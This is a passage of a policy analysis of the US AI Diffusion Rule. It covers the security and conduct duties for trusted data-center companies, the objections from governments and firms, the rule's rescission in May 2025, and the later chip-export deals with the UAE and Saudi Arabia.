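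The ceiling applied to each company separately in each country. Ten trusted companies could each have had 320,000 H100s in Malaysia in 2027, and one company approved in five countries could have had 1.6 million altogether. BIS did not cap the number of trusted companies in a country, so it controlled that number only by deciding which companies to approve.

National status could also have suited an American company with a large project in one country. The 7 percent limit under universal status would have exceeded the national ceiling of 320,000 H100s only for a company that owned more than about 4.6 million of them. As the rule was worded, a smaller company could have placed more chips in Malaysia by giving up universal status, and with it the percentage limits.

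### What a trusted company had to do

Both kinds of status had the same terms, apart from a few paragraphs. The first 12 paragraphs of the Bureau of Industry and Security's supplement no. 10 covered the company's connections and conduct, the next six covered security, and the last covered enforcement.

Data centers had to meet a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, which NVIDIA's *Appendix C* describes as the top level of the US government's security program for cloud services. BIS added nine controls from the government catalog that FedRAMP relies on, and some requirements for the building. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also needed equipment to detect tampering and a procedure to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The operator and the chip supplier had to agree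 on a security plan for shipments, with an inventory on arrival and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft or loss. Old chips had to go through a verifiable disposal process.

Trusted status did not lift the rule's limits on who could store controlled model weights in Tier 2 countries. An Emirati company with national status, however secure, could not have kept them in its own data center in the UAE.

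Where storage was allowed, the operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used. It also had to examine every interface through which someone might extract the weights and limit each one to the data rate it needed to do its job. If that rate would let someone copy the weights out within six months, the interface had to be narrow and closely reviewed, such as one for sending questions to the model.

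That threshold is low. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

This is about one megabit per second, much slower than ordinary home broadband. A chatbot sending 200 characters a second to each user would reach that rate with about 635 users online. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the stricter kind of interface.

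The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who was on a US sanctions list or had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a Tier 3 country. People who had worked for Tier 3 companies needed further checks on their remaining ties. BIS set no time limit on past employment, so a job in a Chinese ministry 20 years earlier would have counted. The operator also needed a program for detecting insider threats.

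A trusted company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, or on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission had listed as security risks. It could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence users as the export rules define them. It had to follow American rules on outbound investment as if it were an American company. BIS would assess its ownership by the standards the US government applies to firms doing classified work.

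The company also had to report any stake in it, or loan to it, from Tier 3 countries. BIS exempted investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, so the threshold for a company worth $100 billion was a thousandth of a percent. The exemption applied only to companies whose shares traded mainly in Tier 1 countries, so a company listed in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi would have had to report every share that a Chinese investor held.

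Trusted companies could not pass chips to anyone in or from Tier 3 without permission, or let customers use them for weapons work or other purposes that the export regulations restrict. They also had to keep customers from using the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive genetic data collection or other human rights violations.

Trusted companies could not train a controlled model outside Tier 1, or rent computing power to a company from outside Tier 1 to train one. They could still run finished models for such customers, and fine-tune a controlled model using up to a quarter as many operations as its original training. The chip ceilings alone would not have prevented companies from training controlled models. A Tier 2 company at its 2027 ceiling would have had 320,000 H100s, which at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate would perform the 10²⁶ operations that define a controlled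 model in about nine days.

Every February and August, the company had to report on its chips and those of its parents and subsidiaries. Two weeks before each report was due, it had to send BIS another on the items it had received under the program. It also had to monitor its own compliance and its customers' use of the chips, and tell BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit its records and facilities.

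### When the duties fell due

Most of supplement no. 10 applied from May 15, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with paragraph 14 (FedRAMP High and the building requirements), paragraph 15 (cybersecurity and model weights) and paragraph 18 (personnel). For these three, applicants had to certify only that they would comply by the later date. BIS also said that companies able to move quickly could use the new authorizations as soon as it published the rule.

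This was a sensible concession to companies that had to rebuild a site or replace staff, but a newly approved company could have received chips for months before its guards, networks and personnel checks met the standard. The rules on ownership, transport and disposal would have applied in the meantime.

Neither date mattered in the end. BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on May 15, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the text stayed in the regulations, and the government's online edition, eCFR, still listed supplement no. 10 in July 2026. By the end of 2026 the supplement's central standard was also out of date, because FedRAMP had replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with classes from A to D, as Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* describes.

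### Plenty of security, almost no safety

Most of these duties serve a security purpose. A few serve a commercial or political one, and several could fit more than one category.

| Duty | Kind of obligation | Evidence an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting chips and buildings | Security | The site itself, access logs, inventories |
| Protecting model weights | Security | Storage machines, limits on data rates |
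| Vetting staff | Security | Personnel files, but little about past work in Tier 3 |
| Dropping Tier 3 equipment and investors | Security and commercial | Equipment lists, share registers, loan agreements |
| Keeping chips within the location limits | Security and commercial | Inventories, ping times |
| Not training controlled models for or in Tier 2 | Security | Records of customers' computing use |
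| Preventing human rights abuses | Political | Customers' activities, which the operator may not see |

The requirement to remove Chinese networking equipment would have lowered the risk of spying and also taken sales from Huawei. The 50 percent limit would have kept large clusters under American jurisdiction, and it would also have kept construction and tax revenue in the United States.

None of the 19 paragraphs required a developer to test what a model could do, build in protections against misuse, or train or release models in a particular way. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that buyers who met "robust security and safety standards" would be able to get large quantities of chips. Supplement no. 10 contains the security standards but no safety standards.

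A few provisions come close to regulating the models themselves. The company had to log and monitor how people used its systems, and to keep checking that customers stayed within the permitted uses. This might have caught some misuse, but the requirement did not include testing the models. Paragraph 15 incorporated a National Security Agency guide to deploying AI systems securely, which is about defending the systems against attackers. The human rights paragraph restricted what customers could do with the chips, but a customer could comply with it and still release a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen. The ban on training in Tier 2 limited where the most advanced models could be trained and for whom, but put no conditions on how a company in California trained one.

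BIS did argue that security supports safety. It observed that leading developers usually build safeguards into their products, such as making a chatbot refuse to help with biological or chemical weapons, and that someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. Guarding the weights therefore protects the safeguards. That is a good reason for the security duties, but they add no safety if the developer hasn't built any safeguards.

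A short exemption at the end of the supplement, for the "intentional publication" of weights, shows the limits of this approach. A company had to keep a powerful model on dedicated machines behind guards and rate limits, but none of the document's requirements applied if it decided to put the model on the internet for anyone to download. The exemption has some logic as export control, since BIS had decided not to control published models, but it would make little sense as a safety policy.

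### Who could check

BIS had a workable plan for verifying the physical and technical duties. An outside assessor would certify each year that the company met the FedRAMP-based standard, and BIS would get access to the certificate. The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP office and to have certified at least one cloud provider at the High level. BIS could also send its own officials to a site. Server counts, entry logs and alarm tests are fairly hard to fake, at least during a visit.

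The training ban was harder to check, but not impossible. At the same 40 percent rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, and a cloud company would notice that much use in a customer's bills. The customer could avoid detection by dividing the work among several providers, none of which would see the total.

For other duties, BIS depended mostly on the company's own monitoring and reports. An operator in Kuala Lumpur can ask a job applicant about former employers in China, but it has few ways to confirm the answer. It can also check that a customer is a registered company without learning who controls it. BIS weakened the reporting in January 2025 by dropping the October 2024 program's requirement to describe what each customer used the computing power for. It still required companies with national status to list their customers, but it required nothing comparable in the regular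 reports of companies with universal status, which would have run the largest data centers.

One clause of the chip-count requirement, read literally, covers only chips installed in Tier 1 countries. This must be a drafting error, because Tier 2 was where BIS feared diversion, and the next clause requires a breakdown of computing power everywhere outside Tier 3.

### Who bore the cost

CSIS notes that many of BIS's requirements were routine for large American cloud companies, which already had established compliance systems and security protocols. These companies also had the staff to handle an application, and needed only one for the whole world. The main burdens for them were the notice periods and the location limits.

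The same text meant more work for a Tier 2 company. Many of these companies had built Chinese networking equipment into their systems because it was cheaper, and CSIS judged that replacing it would be technically complex and costly. National status also required a customer list and proof that the chips stayed in place. It could carry extra conditions and, on the stricter reading, required an agreement between governments. The benefits were also smaller, because the company could not hold the most advanced weights in its own facilities or train models of that size at home.

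CSIS, however, expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clearer terms and thought it well placed to obtain national status. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment, so it had already borne much of the cost. BIS also had reason to require more of companies in places where it saw a higher risk of diversion. But it applied the tougher process by nationality, so a careful operator in Estonia would have faced it even though a careless one in Spain could have applied for universal status.

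The order of the steps made applying riskier for Tier 2 companies. A company had to show that it had already eliminated its dependence on Chinese equipment, so it would have paid for the replacement before knowing whether all four departments would approve its application. If they did, three of them could later vote to revoke the status, and the company could also lose it if its government fell out with Washington. A rejected company would have given up its cheaper supplier and still been subject to its country's limit, whereas an American cloud company denied universal status would still have had unlimited access to chips at home.

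## Objections to the rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, and asked for comments. Exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it, and Donald Trump took office five days into that period. Governments and companies that disliked the rule had the rest of that time to make their case to an administration that had not written it.

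### Who objected, and to what

The European Commission objected to the rule on January 13, the day BIS issued it. In a *Joint Statement*, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that selling advanced chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest, because the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The rule put 17 of the 27 member states in Tier 2. Members of the European Parliament debated the matter on February 11 and argued that the tiers would divide the EU's single market and endanger its common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

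The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the limits could hold back Poland's digital strategy for 2035 and cause tension inside the EU. Carnegie Endowment fellows Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that India and Israel had complained about their exclusion from the top group. If Oracle's account is right, Switzerland and Poland had a particular grievance, because a draft that leaked a few weeks earlier had placed both in the top group.

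These complaints were mostly about rank. Virkkunen and Šefčovič, for instance, did not name any project that the limits would stop.

Companies raised more specific objections. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it came out, and Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home. In Nvidia's January statement, Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret and complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This last complaint was weak because BIS had widened its exception for gaming chips.

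Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal that industry could comment on. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), wrote in *America Last* that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for less in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on February 27. He proposed dropping the numerical limits and the second tier but keeping the security standards and the restrictions on use. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve companies quickly and catch chip diversion.

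By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, "strongly" supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, dated April 29, 2025. It urged the government not to pause the rule even while making changes, and reported that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

Each company's position suited its business, though the arguments may still be good ones. Oracle had large plans in Malaysia that would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. Microsoft could meet the security standards more easily than most of its smaller competitors. Anthropic needed chips in the United States, and told BIS that American labs could not get enough of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the title of its study of the rule.

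### The case for a worldwide rule

On January 14, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), whose subtitle asks whether export controls could create a U.S.-led global AI ecosystem. People who believed export controls could do this usually began their argument with smuggling.

BIS extended its controls to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were reaching China from there. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected new controls on Malaysia and Thailand to move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. A worldwide license requirement would have ended this pattern, at least in principle, because it would have covered every destination.

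Anthropic's examples of smuggling vary in quality. In one, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million. That is about $226 each, when an H100 cost around $25,000, so they can hardly have been leading AI chips. A more relevant example is the $390 million scheme that prosecutors in Singapore alleged, in which firms there supplied DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips.

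Supporters also argued that the existing controls on China were working and that leaks were weakening them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, cited an Epoch AI count in which only three of the 29 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese. Anthropic cited another Epoch AI estimate, that since late 2021 American labs had multiplied their training computation by five each year and Chinese labs by three. These figures are decent evidence for the controls on China, but much weaker evidence that limits on Poland or India would have added anything. IAPS itself wanted the rule replaced by a "strong, streamlined successor" that held importing countries to US export controls, protected model weights stored abroad, and used technology to verify where chips are.

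Both sides cited DeepSeek. Glueck concluded from its R1 model that a Chinese lab could match the current generation of models with weaker chips, and that countries short of American chips would build on such models. Anthropic pointed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the chip embargo was his main constraint and that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power for the same result. Both points can be true, since the embargo made a competitive model more expensive to produce but did not stop DeepSeek from producing one.

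Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described the rule as a compromise among control, promotion and leverage, roughly the three strategies in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 study. The limits on large clusters and model weights served control, the easy terms for most commercial orders served promotion, and the offer of more chips in return for adopting American standards gave Washington leverage. They thought the basic structure made sense and mainly criticized where BIS had set the numbers and whom it had left out.

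Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Anthropic all wanted a stricter limit on purchases without a license. The rule let a buyer in Tier 2 order about 1,700 H100s a year without one, and Anthropic pointed out in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested a limit of about 300, doubling each year for three years, which would have stayed below the original until the third doubling raised it to 2,400.

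### Lost markets

Smith's commercial argument was that customers choosing a cloud provider want to be confident that they can buy more computing later, and customers in Tier 2 now worried that they could not. He predicted that they would turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G telephone networks. By the buyer's test, the limits lowered the value of American access even before any customer had reached them.

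The immediate answer was that China had few chips to spare. CSIS, which was otherwise critical of the rule, put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. CSIS cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American labs and cloud companies would have 14.3 million accelerators, which were more powerful, in the United States alone.

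Glueck reasonably replied that buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that money from customers who cannot buy American chips would help Chinese manufacturers improve. CSIS also thought the gap might narrow in the medium to long term. The objection was therefore weak as a forecast for 2025 but much stronger for the end of the decade.

CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most, followed by India, which had about 3 gigawatts of data centers planned. In Brazil, a developer had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" beside an idle electrical substation. Some of this business would have moved to Tier 1 countries, especially Australia, where American companies could still have sold the chips. Some of the demand was also Chinese. CSIS expected ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 percent of the country's projected capacity,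 and excluding ByteDance was arguably part of the rule's purpose.

Malaysian data center operators faced a more definite loss. They borrow billions to build halls with the power and liquid cooling that the newest chips need, and repayments could have come due while they waited for BIS to approve them as trusted companies. CSIS expected many to lease their halls to American cloud companies that already had universal status, which would leave the American companies with the customers.

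The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in a published comment that American developers need users worldwide to supply data for improving their models. BIS did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so most of that data would probably have kept coming. But users far from a data center would have had slower service, and American companies may have lost some of them as a result.

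### Complexity

Among the rule's critics, Finkle gave its length as more than 200 pages, Glueck as 168 and Smith as 41. The counts may refer to different versions or page formats, since the leaked draft had about 200 pages, according to Glueck, and the Federal Register fits a lot of text on a page.

Glueck's best-known calculation is wrong. The rule let a trusted American company keep up to 25 percent of its computing power in Tier 2, and up to 7 percent in any one country there. Glueck divided 25 by 7, got 3.57, and concluded that the rule had in effect shrunk 143 countries to three and a half. But because 7 percent was a maximum, 3.57 is the smallest number of countries among which a company could have divided its full share. It could also have put half a percent in each of 50 countries.

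His objection to using percentages at all was stronger. A company that installed more chips in Texas, even for harmless office software, could then send more to Malaysia. If a given number of chips in Malaysia is dangerous, installing more in Texas doesn't make it safer. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep an overall limit for that purpose but drop the 7 percent rule, which they thought did little for security.

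Glueck also noted that one of the FedRAMP High controls requires data centers to be under US jurisdiction, and concluded that no site abroad could comply. BIS had asked for a standard *consistent with* FedRAMP High, presumably so that foreign sites could qualify, but a company about to spend heavily on a data center would have wanted written confirmation that they could.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conceded that the rule would create plenty of work for lawyers. But they argued that BIS was trying to solve several problems at once, and that each would come back under a simpler rule. Under Microsoft's proposal to remove the limits, for example, a trusted company would have had no ceilings to calculate, but it would still have had to follow most of the 19 paragraphs of security and conduct duties.

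### Second-tier partners and the way up

Glueck mocked a system that put Israel in the same group as Yemen. Smith had just announced a $700 million data center investment in Warsaw alongside Prime Minister Donald Tusk. He wrote that the leaders of countries like Poland were asking why they were in the second tier, and listed eight other partners with the same complaint, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *Microsoft* (2025), reported Smith's comments as a request to exempt Israel.

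Supporters of the rule could argue that BIS had judged countries by how well they could prevent diversion, and that a loyal ally may still have weak customs enforcement, but few relied on this defense. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the top group, because they posed little risk of smuggling and leaving them out did serious diplomatic harm. They would have kept India in the middle group with a larger limit.

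Expanding the top group would still exclude some countries, and the rule offered those countries larger limits but no way to join the group. CSIS compared this to telling a child that she can never be president. Most children never will be, but they accept that more easily if nobody has ruled it out.

People who agreed on this point still proposed different fixes. CSIS wanted clear requirements for promotion, or failing that a "Tier 2A" with larger limits and faster approvals for countries that had large investments at stake and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to announce that promotion was possible without saying what it would require, to keep its bargaining power. Anthropic suggested agreements in which governments would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working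 with the Chinese military. CSIS's approach seems better, because a parliament is unlikely to rewrite its export laws for a reward that nobody has defined.

### A third supplier

CSIS warned mainly that middle countries might stop relying on either Washington or Beijing, which it called the "Third Way". Governments would first buy all the American chips they could, steer them to national projects and perhaps pool them with their neighbors, while the richer ones paid for their own designs. Specialized chips for a few industrial tasks, or accelerators based on RISC-V (a free and open standard for processor designs), might be enough even if they did not match Nvidia's. CSIS compared the rule to the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE in 2019, after which China began a huge effort to become self-sufficient.

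CSIS believed the rule would remain effective only as long as buyers found complying less burdensome than switching to alternatives, those alternatives stayed too inefficient even for mid-level work, and China's own technology developed more slowly than Washington feared.

CSIS also supplies much of the evidence against this scenario. Most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage, even China was struggling to match the best chips, and customers whose software relies on Nvidia's programming tools find it expensive to switch. CSIS also doubted that Tier 2 developers could escape the controls on weights by promising to publish their models. A cloud company cannot check such a promise before training begins, so it might refuse to rent them the chips. The Third Way was a plausible guess about the 2030s, made within months of the rule's publication.

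### Four possible replacements

By May 8, the administration had signaled that it would repeal the rule but not what would follow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out four options in an article published that day.

They preferred a simpler set of tiers with the changes described above. They thought officials might return to something like it if they tired of adding controls on one smuggling route at a time.

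A second option was an American monopoly, with tight licensing even for allies. They thought this would slow American AI companies, which needed electricity and data center sites in places like Canada, Norway and Australia. It might also lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment, and China's chip factories could then catch up quickly.

The administration could also repeal the rule without replacing it. This would please industry for a while, and a return to the position before January 2025 would be "far from the worst outcome". But smuggling through third countries would continue. If Washington also removed all controls outside the embargoed group, it would lose its leverage over undecided states, and data centers would move to wherever subsidies were highest.

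Finally, it could bargain with each country separately and ask for anything in return for chips, such as lower tariffs or a break with Chinese suppliers. The authors saw some merit in this for the Gulf states, but worried mainly about the government's capacity to do it. The G42 deal alone had taken the Biden administration months, and four departments can each object to a license. Dozens of negotiations and thousands of applications could unintentionally halt exports. Officials might also accept too little for a strategic technology, such as soybean purchases.

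### May 13, 2025

CSIS had thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to embrace and expand the rule, because it would be so useful in negotiations. On May 13, two days before compliance was due, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Companies and partners had made the same complaints in nearly the same words. BIS did not argue that the rule would have failed to keep chips from China.

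Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no date for either. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the text stayed in place for the time being.

BIS therefore never held an exporter to the worldwide license requirement, a country to its limit or a data center operator to the security duties. The four months of argument are good evidence of how people received the design, but they don't show whether the duties would have stopped diversion, or whether Tier 2 countries would have complied, bought from Huawei or built their own chips. Even the evidence of reception needs some care, because people had little to lose by complaining and were all addressing a new administration that might change the terms. In one small example of conduct at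 odds with the complaints, Smith announced Microsoft's investment in Poland in February while warning that the rule was undermining customers' confidence there.

Critics objected mainly to the country list and the numerical limits. Oracle also attacked the security standards, but Microsoft wanted to keep them, and the European commissioners did not mention them.

### The guidance issued the same day

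BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement and soon corrected its description of one of them. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, first reported that the department had "initiated" a rescission. On May 16, the firm added that BIS had updated its press release. In the new version, still dated May 13, the department had only "announced" a rescission. More importantly, BIS had originally stated that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but it now alerted industry to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including Ascend.

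The softer wording is closer to that of BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item subject to US export rules while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS reasoned that any advanced Chinese AI chip had probably been designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology. Sending the designer's plans to the factory would then have required a license, as would sending the finished chips back. BIS presumed that this applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and advised anyone planning to use them to ask the supplier for proof of authorization. Violators risked fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. The only stated exception was for parties that obtained a chip solely to test what it could do.

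Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS had tried to influence buyers by offering more American chips to companies that accepted its conditions. With the new guidance, it threatened companies that chose the main alternative, Huawei's chips, whether or not they had ever asked for American ones. If buyers believed the threat, Huawei's chips became less attractive at no cost to American exporters. But BIS may not have been able to prove a violation against, for example, a company in Kuala Lumpur that bought from Huawei. The words "likely" and "high probability" in the guidance suggest that proving one would have taken some work.

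The second document was about customers who rent computing power. BIS (2025) warned that exporters might need a license to supply chips to a cloud company if they knew it would use them to train models for parties headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The requirement applied only if they also knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's press release had mentioned both training and inference (running finished models), but the policy statement covers only training. The knowledge requirement narrows it further, because few customers disclose that they work for an intelligence agency. However, BIS said it could put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, even if they had broken no rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the warning might also help BIS argue in some cases that a cloud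 company had known what a Chinese customer was doing.

The third, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave sellers 11 warning signs. These included a customer with a residential address and an order too large for personal use, and a data center that could not confirm it had the electricity and cooling to run the chips it was buying. BIS suggested checking who owned new customers, visiting sites or hiring auditors, and looking more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. A 10-megawatt data center can run roughly 7,000 H100s, at about 1,400 watts per chip including servers and cooling. Many of these checks resemble what BIS would have asked of trusted companies under the Diffusion Rule, but they were only suggestions for sellers, and passing them all did not qualify a data center for more chips.

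## Country-by-country deals: the Gulf states and China

After BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, most countries went back to buying chips without a license. BIS kept enforcing its older license requirements for China, the Gulf states and parts of Central Asia, but buyers there no longer had a published standard they could meet to get large numbers of chips. They had to negotiate, and the terms depended on the buyer and on the US government's priorities at the time.

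### Microsoft and G42, 2024

The pattern for the Gulf deals dates from April 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a state-backed technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings and its Huawei equipment, and gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on its board. It also accepted a binding agreement on the secure use of American technology, which the two companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 through arbitration in London.

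The companies did not publish the agreement, so it is hard to judge how strict its security terms were. Microsoft was responsible for much of the enforcement. It understood the technology better than most government inspectors would, but it also had a $1.5 billion stake in its partner's success.

The chips still needed licenses. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the Biden administration never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government, and Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for the licenses. Still, G42 made a large concession that no regulation had required.

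### The promises of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump helped unveil a plan in Abu Dhabi for a campus with five gigawatts of data center capacity. G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners, starting with one gigawatt. At about 1,400 watts per H100, including servers and cooling, five gigawatts could run about 3.5 million H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the United Arab Emirates to about 50,000 over three years, not counting chips for trusted companies and small buyers.

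The governments published some of the terms. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two countries would improve their "Know-Your-Customer" procedures, which verify customers' identities. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power.

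As a commercial term of the deal, the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, the Arab Times reported.

The matching term resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies with universal status keep at least half their computing power at home. Both would make capacity in the United States grow along with capacity abroad. But "invest in" is loose wording, because an Emirati fund that bought 5 percent of a five-gigawatt project in Texas could say it had invested in a data center as large as the Abu Dhabi campus.

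Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. This is the deal's best-known figure, but neither government published it. MEED noted that the White House and State Department had not identified the chips for the campus. By July, Egan was describing the 500,000 as part of the agreement, though she noted that the two sides were still working out the details and the security measures.

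Saudi Arabia's agreement, from the same week, was mostly about investment. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) that the kingdom would invest $600 billion in the United States. Egan counts more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions, across several agreements between companies.

### The licenses of November 2025

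Six months later the Commerce Department licensed the first chips for the Gulf's own AI companies under these agreements. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could have:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP ≈ 133,000 H100s

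That is 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire Tier 2 country through 2027. A trusted company with national status under the rule could have had 26,400 GB300s by the end of 2025 and 71,200 by the end of 2026. G42 and Humain each got about a third more than the 2025 ceiling and about half the 2026 ceiling. They might have done about as well under the rule if they had met its 19 paragraphs of published duties.

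The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This wording suggests that the parties had not settled all the details when the department announced the approvals, though BIS may just have been explaining the requirements.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), tied the approval to "sustained engagement" and listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals.

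### The UAE gets a list of its own

BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, which gives it easier access to many controlled goods, including some military items. The move would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips as well. BIS kept that requirement for the UAE but exempted buyers on a new list:

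- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

BIS set no limit on how many chips these buyers could receive. It did not explain why it had chosen these eight American companies. Others, such as Anthropic, would have to apply.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only 270 days and expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS did not define that phrase, which could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority of the shares to Americans or something less. The definition would greatly affect who controls the largest computing site outside the United States.

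Other companies operating in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which could each block an application under the trusted-company program, have no formal role in the new procedure. BIS considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" but published no standards for guards, networks and staff comparable to those in the trusted-company program.

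The November 2025 licenses included security conditions. BIS did not say whether G42 must apply them to chips it now buys without a license. The May 2025 framework between the two governments may cover this, and the general bans on military and weapons uses by forbidden parties still apply. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. Even so, outsiders can no longer ask whether G42 is following the terms of a license.

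BIS justified the expanded access by citing Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, reasons that had little to do with data centers. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the chips as a reward, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. A reward for past help can strengthen an alliance, but it places no new obligation on the recipient.

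BIS also wrote that it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the exchange Binance using a cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The sequence does not prove that the investment and the favorable treatment were connected, but BIS gave no security reason for singling out MGX, so a reader of the rule cannot exclude a connection.

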